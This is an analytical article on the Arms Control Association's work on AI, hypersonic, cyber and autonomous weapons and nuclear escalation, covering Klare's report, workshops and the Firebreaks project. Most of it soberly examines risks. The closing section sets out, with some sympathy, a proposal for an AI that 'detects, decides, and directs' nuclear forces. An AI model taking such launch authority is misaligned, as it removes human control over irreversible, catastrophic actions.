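# The Arms Control Association's Work on Emerging Military Technologies and Nuclear Risk under Daryl Kimball

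## The association, its people and its work on new military technologies

The Arms Control Association is a nonprofit membership organization in Washington that campaigns for limits on nuclear, chemical, biological and conventional weapons. It was founded in 1971 and publishes a monthly journal, *Arms Control Today*. Since 2018, part of its work has dealt with emerging technologies, meaning new technologies whose military use could change war in unpredictable and dangerous ways. The main examples are artificial intelligence, hypersonic missiles, cyberweapons and autonomous weapons. The association focuses fairly narrowly on whether they could lead to nuclear war. Klare's *Assessing the Dangers* (2023), a report that grew out of articles in the journal, is its fullest coverage of that question.

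Daryl Kimball has run the association since September 2001, according to the Arms Control Association's *Daryl G. Kimball, Executive Director*, and the association also lists him as the journal's publisher. He previously campaigned against nuclear testing at Physicians for Social Responsibility, where he worked from 1989 to 1997 and helped win congressional approval for the 1992 moratorium on US tests. He then led the Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, an alliance of 17 organizations. His main campaigns at the association have concerned treaties and weapons programs: the 2010 New START agreement with Russia, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, and the test ban.

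New technology came late to this agenda, or at least to its backers' descriptions of it. Carnegie Corporation of New York, a philanthropic foundation, has supported the association for many years. In its grant list for the association, the entries for general work in 2017, 2019 and 2021 mention treaties, missile defense, testing and modernization. Emerging technologies first appear in the June 2023 entry, four months after the report came out.

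Michael Klare wrote the report as a senior visiting fellow at the association. From 1985 to 2018 he held a joint appointment as professor of peace and world security studies at five colleges in western Massachusetts, and he has written 15 books.

### Nuclear command and the shortage of time

Much of this work concerns NC3 (nuclear command, control and communications), the systems that warn leaders of attack and carry their orders to nuclear forces. They include satellites and radars that watch for missile launches, command posts where officers interpret the sensor data, and links to submarines, bombers and missile crews. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, distinguishes this equipment from nuclear command and control, which is the exercise of authority over the forces. He said in *Lt. Gen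 Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026) that advanced AI can affect both, but in very different ways.

NC3 is so sensitive because there is little time to respond to an attack. An intercontinental missile needs about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and a missile from a submarine close offshore might need half that or less. Sensors take the first minutes to detect a launch and confirm its track. Officers need more time to decide whether the warning is real and to reach the president. Sending an order to fire back and launching missiles from their silos also take time. The president would have ten minutes or less to decide, by common estimates.

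Part of that deadline comes from policy rather than physics. Submarines at sea would probably survive a first strike and could retaliate hours later. But the silos are at known locations, so a president who wants to use their missiles has to launch them before the incoming warheads land.

Existing warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, Agahi writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026), an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which is separate from the Arms Control Association. Agahi adds that AI could improve how these systems process, verify and present information. The United States is now modernizing its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). *Artificial Intelligence and the Climb to Modernize NC3* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, describes this work as long overdue.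 The United States is therefore deciding where to use AI while it makes decisions about the rest of the system.

### Six articles and a report

Kimball conceived a series called "Arms Control Tomorrow" for *Arms Control Today*, and Klare wrote six articles for it over two years. Each became a chapter of the 2023 report.

| Article | Chapter | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | 1 | Emerging technologies in general, and the debate over their military use |
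| March 2019 | 2 | Autonomous weapons and the laws of war |
| June 2019 | 3 | Hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound |
| November 2019 | 4 | Cyberattacks and the ways they could set off nuclear escalation |
| April 2020 | 5 | Automation of combat decisions, including nuclear command |
| December 2020 | 6 | A strategy for reducing the dangers |

The Arms Control Association posted the finished report on February 7, 2023. Klare did the research and developed the argument. His acknowledgments credit Kimball with the idea for the series of articles that became the report, and with reading the text and suggesting improvements. Shannon Bugos, a senior policy analyst at the association, advised Klare on recent developments, improved the final text, and supplied the glossary and the tables of American, Russian and Chinese hypersonic weapons. Klare also thanks the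 Samuel Rubin Foundation and the European Leadership Network, a London-based group that works on European security, for supporting the project.

The preface opens with a conference at Georgetown University in September 2019, when three of the six articles were already in print. Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI center, had spent half an hour on the military benefits of AI. Klare asked whether he had any doubts about using it in nuclear command and control. Shanahan replied that nobody was a stronger proponent of using AI in the Defense Department, but that this was the one area where he paused. Klare took the exchange as typical of officials, who he says are rushing to adopt the technology while feeling deep anxiety about the results.

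Klare is open about the report's slant. He thought the press and Congress had given plenty of attention to the supposed benefits of these technologies and far less to the risks, so he set out to correct the balance by appraising the likely downsides. He does not deny that the technologies may have benefits, but he does not try to weigh them. The report is therefore a case for caution rather than a net assessment. Klare's main concern is that new weapons will blur the line between conventional and nuclear attack.

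### The workshops of 2021 and 2022

In May 2023 the association published a second report titled *Arms Control Tomorrow* (Bugos, 2023). Unlike the first, it drew on five virtual workshops that the association held between March 2021 and December 2022. Each brought together 12 to 20 former officials and diplomats, policy experts and technical experts from several parts of the world. Participants spent the first half of each workshop defining a technology and the risks it might pose, and the second half discussing measures that could reduce those risks. The German Federal Foreign Office and the European Leadership Network funded the work, and the workshops were part of the network's larger project on technology and nuclear policy. Kimball supported the work and reviewed the report.

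The workshops covered six technologies:

- hypersonic weapons
- cyberoperations against computers anywhere in the nuclear enterprise
- anti-satellite weapons
- military uses of AI
- drones
- lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention

Drones and autonomous weapons shared the last session. Bugos gives two reasons for the choice of technologies. Armed forces already had them or would have them within about ten years, and governments and civil society had already begun to discuss them. The second reason makes the agenda practical, but it also excludes any technology that nobody had yet taken up in a diplomatic forum. Not everything on the list is new. Bugos points out that China's anti-satellite program has roots in the 1960s and that a handful of AI applications are about as old.

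Bugos drew four themes from the discussions. New technologies could speed up a conflict, leaving leaders with less time and too much information. They could increase uncertainty about what an operation is and what the adversary intends. They could reduce the human role, as overwhelmed officials rely more on machines to sort data and compare options. And they could encourage arms racing. The participants spoke under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not say who said it. This probably made the discussions franker, but it also means readers cannot tell how many of the experts shared a given worry or how strongly the others disagreed.

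Bugos sorts the remedies by how soon governments could achieve them. Crisis communication lines, shared definitions, norms, unilateral declarations and confidence-building measures are likely achievable within five years. More formal arrangements between two or more countries, including treaties, are goals for the next ten years or beyond. The five-year period ends in 2028, and progress on shared definitions, at least, looks slow. Kimball wrote in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (September 2026) that there were still no agreed definitions for the principle that a human must stay "in the loop" on nuclear use.

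### The Firebreaks project

After 2023 the Arms Control Association narrowed its attention to AI. Its November 2024 issue brief, *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*, faulted existing efforts to govern military AI for neglecting two routes to nuclear escalation. One is the wide deployment of autonomous weapons. The other is decision-support software, which interprets incoming data and offers commanders a ranked or filtered set of responses.

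Two months later, Carnegie Corporation of New York asked for proposals on how new technologies affect nuclear risk. It chose seven grantees and gave the association $500,000, the top of its range, according to its announcement, *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025). The 24-month grant dates from September 11, 2025 and funds a project titled "Firebreaks: Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Operations."

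The partners seem to have changed early on. Carnegie's announcement in mid-October 2025 named the European Leadership Network and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment. The Arms Control Association's *Firebreaks* page lists the European Leadership Network and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, a research group at the University of California. A researcher from the Berkeley lab is already among the grantees in Carnegie Corporation of New York's *How Are Modern Technologies Affecting Nuclear Risks?* (2025), a set of interviews from later that October.

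The partners start from the view that analysts in their field have explored at length how AI could make a nuclear crisis worse, but that their recommendations have been "tentative and scattershot," in the words of the European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* page. This is partly because military AI is new and partly because nuclear operations are secret. Meanwhile, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators in 2025 that the command was building AI into nuclear command and control to "accelerate human decision-making."

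The work has three phases:

1. Scholars of AI policy and of nuclear operations draw up a menu of specific policies for reducing the risks.
2. The partners test those policies for the United States, partly through tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis.
3. Experts on other nuclear-armed states judge whether the proposals would work there too.

The European Leadership Network's main job is to find those experts through its contacts in Europe.

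The design is sensible, though tabletop exercises can show only so much. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, a 2025 feature for the association's journal, Shanahan wrote that no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command enterprise in a real crisis, and that exercises and wargames are crucial but insufficient. The test on other countries may be the hardest part. Shanahan has also said that no other nuclear power organizes its decision-making exactly as the United States does, so a safeguard that fits the American chain of command may have no obvious place in the Chinese or Russian one. Xiaodon Liang, the association's senior policy analyst, said in the Carnegie interviews that a solution must be effective and that the authorities responsible for it must also be able to understand and audit it.

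Zia Mian and Alexander Glaser of Princeton University, who have a Carnegie grant, do not accept that the danger has arrived. They said in the same interviews that they saw little evidence of any nuclear-armed state significantly changing its strategy because of the past decade's innovations. However, Firebreaks is mostly about accidents and misjudgments in operations, which could happen even if strategy stayed the same.

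The project has about nine months of its grant left, and its web pages list neither a menu of policies nor exercise results. The term "firebreaks" is already in use. In July, Nikita Gryazin called for "layered firebreaks" in the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) to keep AI tools away from data and functions beyond their authorized role. Kimball used the term in his September 2026 editorial for automated safeguards that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. Neither presented the idea as a finding of the project.

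### The 2026 briefing and the journal

On September 11, 2026, the association held a briefing at the National Press Club in Washington, with Shanahan as the main speaker. The Arms Control Association's announcement of the event, *Mitigating the Risks of AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026), lists a panel that included Herb Lin of Stanford University, who had advised Bugos's project, and Matthew Sharp, a former State Department official now at MIT. Kimball had asked Shanahan to revisit his 2025 article. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) quotes the article's warning that AI that merges many data sources into a single picture of a battle can give leaders false confidence in what they see. At the briefing, Shanahan went further, saying that the most consequential risks may come less from giving AI authority over nuclear weapons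 than from how it changes what commanders believe and how fast they have to act.

The journal covered the subject regularly that year. In July it published *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026), in which the organizers of a new initiative urged governments, AI companies and security experts to shape the technology together before today's choices become constraints. That month Kimball also spoke about AI and nuclear war to an assembly of Nobel laureates at the Vatican. The November issue printed Shanahan's remarks from the briefing alongside Darryl Scarborough's feature *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), on how security agreements could turn the principle of human control into working safeguards.

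These feature articles are not association policy. The Arms Control Association states in the journal that articles express only their authors' views, and Bugos's report carries a similar disclaimer. Klare, by contrast, used the phrase "we at the Arms Control Association" in his preface.

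## Strategic stability and the ways new weapons could break it

The nuclear argument in *Assessing the Dangers* starts from strategic stability, a condition in which nuclear-armed states have no incentive to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. The term has no accepted formal definition, and Klare takes his from *New Technologies & Strategic Stability* (2020), by Christopher Chyba of Princeton University. Under this condition, even states already fighting a conventional war hold back from nuclear use because they know it would bring devastating retaliation. Each side therefore has to believe that enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack to hit back. A government that stops believing this may decide it has to use its weapons before it loses them. *Deterring or Spiralling* (2025), a study from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), calls this a "use-them-or-lose-them"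 dynamic.

Chyba wrote that new technologies may threaten stability or enhance it. He judged them by how fast they advance and spread, how they affect deterrence and defense, and whether they directly affect decisions in a crisis. Klare borrows the definition but looks almost entirely at the threats, in keeping with his aim of correcting an imbalance. This focus matters most for hypersonic missiles and cyber operations, because some of their uses may be stabilizing.

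Klare usually writes "accidental or inadvertent" escalation without separating the two, though they differ. Accidental escalation starts with a fault, such as a sensor reporting missiles that do not exist or a weapon firing without orders. Inadvertent escalation can occur without a fault, when one side deliberately attacks a target such as a radar for ordinary military reasons and the other interprets the attack as the start of something much worse. Better testing can prevent accidents, but it cannot prevent that misinterpretation.

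Worries about inadvertent escalation are older than today's emerging military technologies. Barry Posen published a book on the subject in 1991, which the Atlantic Council (2021) counts among the most important works in the field. Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov wrote in *Entanglement* that politicians and military experts, including Russian ones, underestimate the danger of inadvertent escalation because they expect any escalation to be deliberate.

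### The argument in four steps

Klare makes his main argument in pieces over several chapters. Put together, it has four steps:

1. In a conventional war, the major powers would strike each other's radars, missile batteries and command centers early.
2. Many of these targets also serve nuclear forces.
3. The state under attack could not tell in time what its enemy was attacking, or with what.
4. Fearing the loss of its nuclear weapons, it might launch them.

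There is good evidence that the United States intends to use hypersonic missiles for early strikes. The general who led the Army's hypersonic work said in 2020 that the missiles would create "lines of penetration" through enemy defenses, and congressional researchers listed command centers and air defenses among the targets the United States might need to hit promptly. Klare infers that Russia and China have the same intention largely from the weapons they are building.

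James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace uses the term "entanglement" for the overlap between conventional and nuclear systems. The major powers use the same warning sensors and communications links for both kinds of forces because this is cheaper and more convenient. Some Russian and Chinese mobile missiles can also carry either kind of warhead. In *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018), Acton argued that nonnuclear weapons can increasingly threaten shared systems, even those in space or far from the fighting, so confining a war to one region may not protect them.

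Klare distinguishes two kinds of ambiguity that a defender can face. With warhead ambiguity, the defender cannot tell whether an incoming missile is nuclear. With target ambiguity, it knows the missile is conventional but cannot tell whether the attacker is targeting its conventional or nuclear forces. Concern about warhead ambiguity led Congress to bar funding for conventional glide vehicles on intercontinental missiles, which Russia might have mistaken for nuclear ones.

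The last step is the hardest to support. Klare himself thinks no major power is likely to start a nuclear exchange with another, since each knows what would happen to its own country. A leader who launches for fear of a nuclear attack turns a possible catastrophe into a near-certain one, and the United States and Russia have good reason to wait because their submarines at sea could still retaliate after an attack. The best evidence on the other side is the Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, which treated an attack on American NC3 systems as possible grounds for a nuclear response, though such threats may be partly bluff.

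*Escalation through Entanglement* also lends the argument some support by describing two mechanisms of escalation besides the fear of losing the arsenal. In a "misinterpreted warning", the target takes an attack on its shared systems as preparation for nuclear use. In a "damage-limitation window", it fears losing its chance to limit the harm from a nuclear war, perhaps because the attack is blinding sensors its missile defenses need.

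Klare doesn't estimate the odds of this sequence. HCSS says they are hard to estimate because nobody knows exactly how the technologies will develop, how states will deploy them or how rivals will perceive this. Still, each step is only a possibility, and the probabilities multiply. If each step had an even chance of happening once the earlier ones had occurred, the full sequence would occur in one war out of 16. That rate is consistent with the record of no nuclear use so far, but it is still far too high for comfort.

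### Hypersonic missiles

Hypersonic weapons come in two main types. A rocket carries a glide vehicle to the edge of the atmosphere, where it separates and glides to its target without power. A hypersonic cruise missile flies lower, on an air-breathing engine. The tables that Bugos compiled for Klare show how the main programs stood in early 2023:

| Weapon | Warhead | Speed | Range (km) | Status in early 2023 |
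|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avangard (Russia) | Nuclear, possibly conventional | Mach 20+ | 6,000 | Deployed 2019 |
| Kinzhal (Russia) | Either | Mach 10 | 2,000 | Reportedly operational 2018 |
| Tsirkon (Russia) | Conventional, possibly nuclear | Mach 5–8 | 500–1,000 | Deployed January 2023 |
| DF-17 (China) | Probably either | Mach 5–10 | 1,800–2,500 | Deployed 2020, by some reports |
| Dark Eagle (United States) | Conventional | Mach 5+ | 2,775 | Prototype due in fiscal 2023 |

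Dark Eagle missed its target date by at least two years after failed and cancelled tests, and in 2026 Russia and China still field more of these weapons than the United States does. Perry World House (2026), a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that New START covered Avangard because it is launched on an intercontinental missile, but that the treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor. No arms control treaty now limits any weapon in the table.

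Klare writes that a defender might have as little as five minutes to assess a hypersonic attack, against up to 30 for an intercontinental missile. The five-minute figure does not fit his own tables. He says a glide vehicle could cover 2,000 miles in that time, but this would require a speed of 24,000 miles an hour, or more than Mach 30. The flight would take roughly a quarter of an hour at Mach 10 and more than half an hour at Mach 5. Five minutes is realistic at Mach 10 for a target about 600 miles away. But an ordinary ballistic missile can cover that distance in under ten minutes, so much of the time pressure comes from putting missiles close to their targets. Hypersonic weapons add to the difficulty by flying lower, so ground radars detect them later, and by turning, which hides their destination.

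The risk of escalation also depends on who strikes whom. A Kinzhal flying toward an air base in Poland cannot threaten American silos or submarines, whatever its warhead, so Washington would have little reason to fear for its arsenal. An American strike on Russian or Chinese mobile missiles is much more dangerous because some of those missiles belong to the nuclear force, and Moscow or Beijing could easily take the strike as an attempt to disarm it. Klare sees this as the more severe risk, and his argument is strongest here.

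Avangard, by contrast, could be stabilizing by Chyba's definition. If the glide vehicle assures Moscow that it could still retaliate after a first strike, Moscow should be less anxious to launch early. Russia says it built the weapon to get past American missile defenses after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and China seems to have had similar reasons for some of its work. Klare reports Russia's motive but does not count it in the weapon's favor.

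### Cyberattack

A cyberattack can disrupt a country's nuclear command systems, and the victim may see only that something has stopped working. Klare argues that malware in these systems is dangerous even if nobody activates it. Technicians who find hostile code in a warning network cannot easily tell whether it was meant to copy data or to shut the network down, because both require much the same access. If a screen then goes blank during a crisis, leaders may assume that an intruder is shutting the network down and that missiles will follow.

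The damage here comes from a state's suspicion of malware, whether or not the malware exists. Suspicion can also encourage caution, since an officer who distrusts the warning network has a reason to disbelieve an alarm, but Klare considers only leaders who assume the worst.

He also describes a slower route, in which two countries trade cyberattacks on each other's power grids and banks until one of them resorts to missiles. This is ordinary escalation and does not depend on entanglement.

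There is little public evidence about how a nuclear power reacts to finding an intruder in its command systems. Klare cites the Stuxnet virus, which damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, and reported American sabotage of North Korean missile tests. For the NC3 systems of the United States, Russia and China, he relies mostly on what analysts believe or assume. Trinkunas and Lin add in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that the US government has acknowledged using cyber capabilities in its 2025 attack on Iranian nuclear facilities. Of these targets, only North Korea had nuclear weapons, and the reported sabotage there affected tests in peacetime.

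Trinkunas and Lin also think that spying on an opponent's networks may help a government understand the opponent's intentions before and during a crisis. The same intrusion could therefore reassure the government but alarm the opponent if it discovers the spying.

### Autonomous weapons, and a different argument about them

Autonomous weapons could cause nuclear escalation more directly. Klare imagines swarms of drones that coordinate among themselves to hunt down missile submarines and mobile missiles, the forces a state counts on to survive a first strike. An attack on them would threaten the state's ability to retaliate, so the danger does not depend on confusion. Even suspecting that a rival had such swarms might lead a government to keep its weapons on higher alert, which would make accidents more likely.

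Klare asks whether the captain of a hunted submarine might fire its missiles rather than lose them. This is less plausible than it sounds, at least for the United States, because its submarine crews can't launch without a code from outside the vessel. Klare also considers armed drones that lose contact with their controllers and attack a command center on their own. That would be closer to accidental escalation, since nobody would have chosen the attack.

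The swarms were still a future possibility when Klare wrote. He found that few weapons in service could search for, select and attack targets without human help, and the US Navy had not yet deployed a purpose-built unmanned warship. Three years later, Trinkunas and Lin still wrote only that widespread sensors, AI and precise conventional weapons "may" put mobile nuclear forces at risk.

Most of Klare's chapter on autonomous weapons is about the laws of war, which require armed forces to distinguish combatants from civilians and keep attacks proportionate. Klare describes proportionality as using no more force than the objective needs, though lawyers usually define it as avoiding civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military gain. He doubts that software can make such judgments. Fighters may hide a rocket launcher under a tarpaulin on an ordinary pickup truck, and in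 one laboratory experiment an image classifier repeatedly identified a turtle as a rifle. The chapter also covers the question of who would answer for an unlawful killing and the moral objection to letting machines decide to kill people at all.

The humanitarian argument applies just as much when a drone kills civilians in a war between two non-nuclear states. A drone that obeys the laws of war could destroy a remote radar station, harm no civilians and still convince a nuclear power that a first strike had begun. A rule that solved the humanitarian problem might therefore do little for strategic stability.

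### What the war in Ukraine tests

Russia was the first country to use hypersonic missiles in combat, in Ukraine. General Tod Wolters, the head of US European Command, told senators in March 2022 that Russia had launched several, mostly at military targets. Defense One (2022) found it unclear why Russia was using missiles built to defeat the world's best air defenses against a country without such defenses. By May Russia had fired about 10 to 12, according to the Washington Examiner's *Russian hypersonic missiles in Ukraine have not ‘been a game-changer,’ US says*. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told a House subcommittee that, apart from their speed, the missiles had produced no "really significant or game-changing effects."

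Milley's judgment counts against the idea that these missiles transform war, and so against the advantage that supposedly tempts states to use them first. But it was an early judgment based on a small number of shots, and it reveals little about nuclear escalation because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons that it might launch for fear of losing them. At the same hearing, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin doubted that Putin's use of the missiles would necessarily lead to the use of a nuclear weapon, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak.

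Ukraine's own attacks are a better test. Its drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir in May 2024, and in June 2025 drones launched from trucks hit nuclear-capable bombers at several air bases. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. The attacks were close to what Klare feared, but Ukraine could not follow up with a nuclear strike, so Moscow had less reason to think one was coming.

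*False Sense of Supremacy* (2023), an article on the war, argues that new technologies made Russia overconfident before the invasion and then mostly failed to deliver victories, after which Moscow relied more on nuclear threats. On this view, the technologies raise the risk of escalation through their effect on leaders' perceptions. Klare's argument is also about what leaders believe, so the two differ mainly in timing. Klare worries about the minutes after a strike, while the article covers the months before a war and the years after it. It also warns against complacency, because new actors and shorter timescales could make the next conflict different.

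Trinkunas and Lin judge that new weapons in Ukraine have so far not contributed to nuclear escalation. They suggest that the war may show the stability-instability paradox, in which rivals who both fear nuclear war feel freer to hurt each other below that level. Precise long-range conventional weapons might help by giving leaders an alternative to nuclear weapons. But they say this reading may be too optimistic and note that the Biden administration seriously feared Russian nuclear use in the autumn of 2022.

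### India and Pakistan, May 2025

The brief war between India and Pakistan is a harder case for Klare's argument, because both sides had nuclear weapons. In his September 2026 editorial for the Arms Control Association, Kimball warned that autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting could attack "nuclear weapons-related infrastructure" and prompt nuclear retaliation. He then wrote that India had launched "such an attack" in 2025. He did not name the site or the weapon, and it is unclear whether he meant that India used autonomous weapons or only that it attacked this kind of target.

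Perry World House confirms that Indian airstrikes reached deep inside Pakistan but does not say what they hit. News reports at the time said Indian missiles struck Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, near the headquarters of the Strategic Plans Division, which manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. Pakistan's prime minister said India had used BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile. Pakistan also reported attacks by Harop drones, which can loiter over an area and home in on radars. India's air force denied hitting Kirana Hills, a site that commentators had linked to nuclear storage.

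Kimball's claim is therefore true only in a loose sense. A base so close to the nuclear headquarters is arguably nuclear-related, and Pakistani officers could have wondered about India's real aim. But the public record does not show that India hit warheads, the headquarters or the links that carry launch orders. BrahMos flies to a target that people have already chosen. The Harop is closer to an autonomous weapon, but no public evidence ties it to the strike on Nur Khan.

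Much of Klare's sequence occurred. India struck military targets within days, at least one in a sensitive place, and Pakistan had only minutes to interpret each attack. Yet Pakistan did not use nuclear weapons. The most likely reason is that a few strikes on air bases could not have disarmed a country with about 170 warheads, so its leaders did not have to choose between using the arsenal and losing it. This fits Chyba's account of stability quite well and suggests that an attack's scale matters more than whether some of its targets have a nuclear role.

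One crisis cannot show how large the risk is. Even if a war like this had a one-in-ten chance of going nuclear, it would most likely end without nuclear use. The outcome is therefore only weak evidence against a risk of a few percent. It is strong evidence against the view that hitting a nuclear-related site usually leads to a launch, but Klare never claimed that.

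## AI in nuclear command: the case against automation and the replies

Chapter 5 of *Assessing the Dangers* is about using software to help interpret enemy attacks. Pakistan's leaders had minutes to do this for each Indian attack in May 2025. Klare opens the chapter with the computers that take control of the American arsenal in the films *WarGames* and *The Terminator*, and concedes that no Pentagon plan looks quite like them. He worries about a more ordinary arrangement, in which people keep the final say over a launch but machines assess the enemy's moves and narrow down the possible responses.

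### Why automation appeals

Satellites, radars and aircraft send commanders more data than they can absorb, and faster weapons leave less time to absorb it. Software could sort the data almost instantly and flag whatever needs a response, and decision-support software could then give the president a list of options. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review called for rebuilding the whole nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system, which the Congressional Budget Office estimated would cost $77 billion over ten years. The rebuild gave the Pentagon a clear opportunity to add such tools.

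The report says the review named increased automation as a specific goal, but *‘Skynet’ Revisited* (Klare, 2020), the article on which the chapter is based, says the review did not. Both versions then explain that much of the equipment was already automated. That explanation only makes sense if increased automation was not a specific goal, so the word "not" was probably omitted during editing.

A more important change is that the 2023 chapter leaves out one of the claimed benefits of AI that Klare included in 2020, that it could tell false warnings of nuclear attack from real ones. This may be the best safety argument for automation, yet the chapter omits it even though Klare notes that the Cold War was full of false alarms.

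### JADC2 and the nuclear network

Klare's main example is Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or JADC2, a Pentagon program to connect the sensors and weapons of all the armed services. Its first task was data fusion, in which software compresses reports from many sensors into a short summary. Later, algorithms would recommend a target and a weapon. In a September 2020 test of the Air Force's part of the system, AI-powered processors interpreted sensor data, chose a response and directed a howitzer to fire at a mock cruise missile.

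The program was meant mainly for conventional forces. Klare relies on statements by two officers to connect it to nuclear weapons. General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in 2020 that NC3 would "operate in significant elements of JADC2", though some parts would have to stay separate. Admiral Chas Richard, the head of US Strategic Command, told senators in March 2022 that the two systems had to overlap "to a great extent". Klare infers that in a crisis the conventional network might automatically feed data into nuclear warning systems and push them to a higher level of alert, so that software would entangle the two. In 2020 he wrote that this "will" happen, but in 2023 he wrote only that it is possible. The later wording is fairer, because two systems can share communications links without sharing an AI's conclusions.

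The Pentagon has since extended the program to allies and renamed it Combined JADC2. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, said in February 2024 that a first working version was ready. A year later the Government Accountability Office found that the Pentagon still had no overall framework to guide the work or measure its progress. The public record does not show how much software the nuclear system now shares with Combined JADC2. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, two analysts who had written about nuclear AI in 2024, judged in *When the world's at stake* (War on the Rocks, June 2026) that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Defense Department, though work on it had not stopped.

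### Klare's objections and how they have aged

Klare raises five objections to automating nuclear command. They concern the software of 2020, and some have held up much better than others.

He first argues that the technology was immature, because machine-learning systems failed in ways nobody could predict or explain and skilled opponents could fool them with false inputs. The models of 2026 are far more capable and fail less often at most tasks. But rare failures are the ones that matter in nuclear command, and a system that almost never fails gives its users little chance to learn how it goes wrong. Better models also do not remove the separate problem of hacking, since attackers can use them too.

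The second objection is that machines cannot judge intent or context. If an enemy moves troops, a human analyst can use the political situation to judge whether the move is an attack or a normal rotation. Klare's main example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when the warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov waited, then told his superiors that he thought it was a computer error, and he was right. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with so few missiles.

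Klare concludes that machines are incapable of such doubts. This is no longer a good argument, because a current language model could easily produce Petrov's reasoning if it had the same facts. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Herbert Lin of Stanford uses another false alarm to show the need for those facts. In November 1979 someone loaded a training tape into an American warning computer, which then displayed what looked like a full attack. Lin thinks an AI that combined all the warning data would almost certainly have classified the attack as real, since a realistic tape contains all the data a real attack would produce. But that depends on where the AI gets its data. Officers in 1979 checked with the sensor sites, which had detected nothing, and software connected directly to those sites might have found the same.

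Klare's third objection, the lack of real data, is as strong as ever. Engineers can use data from many missile tests and space launches to train software to detect a missile in flight. But there are no examples of a state preparing a surprise nuclear attack on another nuclear power, and a more intelligent model cannot supply them. Human analysts lack these examples too, and Klare does not show that they handle the gap better.

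Automation bias, the tendency of people under stress to trust a machine over their own judgment, probably gets worse as models improve. An officer who has seen the software be right a thousand times has good reason to trust it the next time, and little practice at catching its mistakes. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, published in AI Frontiers, replies that political leaders are too sure of themselves to defer to an AI on a launch. That is plausible for the president's decision, but the officers who tell the president what is happening may still defer to the AI, and a self-confident leader can act on a bad report.

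The last objection is the danger of a "flash war", a term modeled on the stock market's flash crash of May 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and prices plunged within minutes. Scharre imagines the warning software of rival states doing something similar. One side's system misidentifies a movement as preparation for an attack and orders precautions, the other side's system treats those precautions as confirmation, and so on. This risk depends less on the quality of the models than on what governments let them do. The trading programs could buy and sell without human approval. Requiring a person to approve each change in alert would slow the cycle, though not by much if that person approved everything the software suggested. Scharre proposes a military equivalent of the "circuit breakers" that now halt trading when prices move too fast.

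### What commanders believe

Shanahan moved the argument away from the launch decision in his September 2025 article for the Arms Control Association. American doctrine divides nuclear command and control into five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making decisions and directing the forces. A promise that a human will decide on nuclear use directly covers only decision-making. AI could reshape monitoring and planning without breaking that promise.

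The equipment is just as hard to fence off. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and a huge number of conventional sensors and networks feed into them or could do so. Shanahan describes four ways in which AI might influence a nuclear decision from outside or within this tangle:

- An error in one model could spread through others that rely on its output.
- AI in conventional weapons or intelligence systems could shape what nuclear commanders see without their knowing it.
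- Analysts could use language models for assessments that later feed into nuclear planning.
- AI agents could take actions across networks that nobody predicted or approved.

An analyst might ask a language model to summarize reports on Chinese missile movements, and the summary might omit that the units hold an exercise every spring. If other offices quote the summary, it could look like an established finding by the time it reaches Strategic Command, even though nobody has automated any part of the nuclear system. Shanahan wants agencies to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure would take little effort, but it would work only if the officials who receive an assessment knew how the original analysts had used AI.

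Shanahan also wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. This is hard to reconcile with General Cotton's Senate testimony six months earlier, which Shanahan quotes in part. His main argument still holds, because it does not depend on direct integration.

At the association's 2026 briefing, Shanahan said that the most advanced models increase automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer over one's own judgment, and also bring a "more insidious" problem he called "epistemic capture". The name suggests that the AI would shape a person's own judgment, because it has already selected and worded the information that person relies on. A commander could then reject every recommendation and still see the crisis as the software presented it.

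In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) raise the related concern that present-day AI could amplify leaders' mental blind spots and flood them with information in a crisis. If so, AI could worsen the overload it is supposed to reduce. The evidence for these concerns is thin so far. Shanahan's article gives no case in which AI distorted a nuclear assessment, although secrecy would probably hide any such case.

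### The case for a larger role

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin made the boldest proposal in 2019. They argued that attacks might soon arrive too quickly for the existing system to respond, and that the United States might need an AI that "detects, decides, and directs strategic forces" according to decisions people had made in advance. There is some logic to this, because an enemy that believed it could destroy the silos and kill the president before any order went out might be tempted to try, and a guaranteed response would remove the temptation.

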